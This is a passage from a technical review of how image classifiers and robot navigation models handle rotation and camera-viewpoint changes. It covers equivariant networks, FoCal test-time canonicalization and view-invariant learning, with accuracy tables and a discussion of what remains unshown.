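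The responses have shifted by one place but are otherwise unchanged. This is equivariance, and the position of the 3 shows which way the edge faces. The largest response is 3 in both cases, so a network that keeps only the maximum is invariant to quarter turns. It needs no rotated training images for this, but each filter takes four times as many calculations. The designer must also choose in advance which rotations to include.

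The trick depends on a fixed rule that turns one picture into the other, and no such rule exists for rotation in depth. Rotations in three dimensions also follow fixed rules, but they act on the bus rather than on its photograph. Two buses with identical fronts can have different sides, so the front view doesn't determine the side view. Singhal and colleagues note that equivariant networks can handle 3D rotation when the input is a cloud of points in space, but not when it is an ordinary picture.

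Dinh and Deny tried to learn the rule from examples instead. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, leaving out nines, turned by up to 72 degrees either way in steps of 36. The network learned an operation on its internal representation that corresponds to a 36-degree turn. Applying it five times corresponds to a half turn, which the network never saw in training. To classify a new digit, the method undoes each possible turn and keeps the result that best resembles upright examples.

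Accuracy stayed nearly level over the full circle, while a similar network without the operation became much less accurate outside the trained angles. The method also handled unseen combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts. This is the clearest case here of a gain that extends beyond the trained range, but it was shown only for digits on a checkerboard. Dinh and Deny say that nobody has yet made such methods work outside the training range on large, complex image sets. They also say it is unclear how many layers a network would need before rotation in depth becomes a simple operation.

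### Turning the picture before classifying it

Singhal and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and change its input. Their method, FoCal, makes several versions of the picture, scores how usual each one looks, and passes the best to the classifier. This is called *test-time canonicalization*. For a picture x and a set of possible transformations t, it chooses

$$t^* = \arg\min_t \left[\gamma_1 E_{CLIP}(t(x)) + \gamma_2 E_{diff}(t(x))\right]$$

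where γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. E_CLIP is low when the picture strongly matches one of CLIP's labels. E_diff is low when Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can accurately predict noise added to the picture, a sign that the picture looks ordinary. In some tests the team used only the CLIP score to save time.

For in-plane rotation, the method compares eight versions 45 degrees apart:

| ImageNet accuracy | ResNet-50 | ViT | CLIP |
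|---|---|---|---|
| Upright pictures, no correction | 73.3% | 79.4% | 77.1% |
| Upright pictures, FoCal | 64.4% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Randomly turned, no correction | 49.0% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| Randomly turned, FoCal | 62.4% | 71.2% | 73.9% |
| Randomly turned, then perfectly uprighted | 70.8% | 77.4% | 75.3% |

FoCal sometimes rotates a picture that was already upright, which considerably lowers the accuracy of the weaker classifiers. By these figures, using it on every picture helps ResNet-50 only if more than about 40% of pictures arrive at a random angle. For CLIP the threshold is about 22%. A filter that leaves upright pictures alone would lower both thresholds, and in a preliminary test the team detected upright pictures with 95% accuracy.

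To handle out-of-plane rotation, FoCal needs surfaces that the picture doesn't show. It uses a generator, TRELLIS, to produce a full 3D object from the picture, inventing the hidden surfaces. FoCal then renders the object from up to 60 directions and picks the most usual view. On the views of Objaverse objects that were hardest for the classifier, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 62.0%.

Most of that gain remains when the view is chosen at random. A random render of the generated object scored 56.2% on the hardest views, against 61.6% for FoCal in the same comparison. Choosing well mattered more for the easiest views, where a random render scored 75.3% and FoCal 93.3%. TRELLIS was trained on Objaverse, so it may have had an unfair advantage in predicting what the hidden sides look like.

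The results on CO3D's real video frames have a similar problem. FoCal raised accuracy from 5.7% to 49.5%, but the team had selected frames where the classifier gave the correct label a low score. Almost any change to such a frame can help, and rotating it by a random angle in the image plane raised accuracy to 38.8%.

The method needs no training, and because it changes only the picture, it could in principle work with a commercial model whose weights are secret. But it is slow. Correcting an in-plane rotation took about half a second per picture and eight times the usual computation, and correcting the viewpoint took 13.3 seconds. The code was not optimised for speed, and much of the scoring could run in parallel.

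### A camera in a new position

Mounting a robot's camera higher or lower creates a milder version of the problem. In *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, Sun, Weng and colleagues (2025) adapted robots that follow written directions through a building to handle such changes. They trained the network to represent the standard view of a place and the view from a shifted camera similarly. They also used a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the standard view, to correct the new model's predictions of where there is a path.

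In simulated buildings it hadn't seen during training, one navigation model reached its goal in 46.8% of attempts when the camera's height and tilt varied. Retraining it on varied views raised this to 49.8%, and the full method raised it to 54.6%. Success with the standard camera rose from about 57% to 58%.

Sun and colleagues then tested two versions of the model at two extreme camera positions. One version had trained on shifts of up to 0.5 metres and 30 degrees, a range that just includes both positions. The other had trained on shifts of up to 0.4 metres and 20 degrees, which excludes them.

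| Camera position | Original model | Inside the trained range | Outside the trained range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m lower, tilted by 30° | 36.3% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 m higher, tilted 30° the other way | 46.6% | 52.3% | 52.1% |

The gain therefore held just outside the trained range, at 10 centimetres and 10 degrees beyond it. A real robot with its camera slightly below the trained heights raised its success rate from 28% to 44% in an office and from 20% to 48% in a lounge, with 25 attempts in each. The extra training took 48 hours, compared with about 11.5 days for the original model, and added no noticeable delay while the robot was moving.

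Newer work on robot arms tries to avoid collecting more views. *InfiNoVA* (2026) adds computer-generated views to existing demonstrations, so the robot's model needs no redesign or measurement of where the camera is. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) instead tries to correct the shift in the image encoder's output caused by moving the camera.

### What no method has yet shown

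None of these studies shows a large gain on real photographs of tipped-over objects from categories missing from the training views. The new objects used to test VIAT came from categories it had trained on. VIAT's training images and Omniview-Tuning's 3D renders showed objects only from the upper hemisphere, so neither method had a proper view of an object's underside. In the navigation study, the camera moved but the furniture stayed upright.

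No one has shown that learning to handle one kind of change helps much with another. A model trained on many camera angles might be no better at recognising a bus half hidden behind a wall. Omniview-Tuning made most models worse at recognising drawings.

The methods also lack a common test. A fair test would use photographs of the same new objects upright and tipped over, run every method on both sets, and report the accuracy drop and computing time. It would also need to include a recent large model with none of these methods applied, because the small gain for MetaCLIP suggests that better general training may already provide much of what they add.
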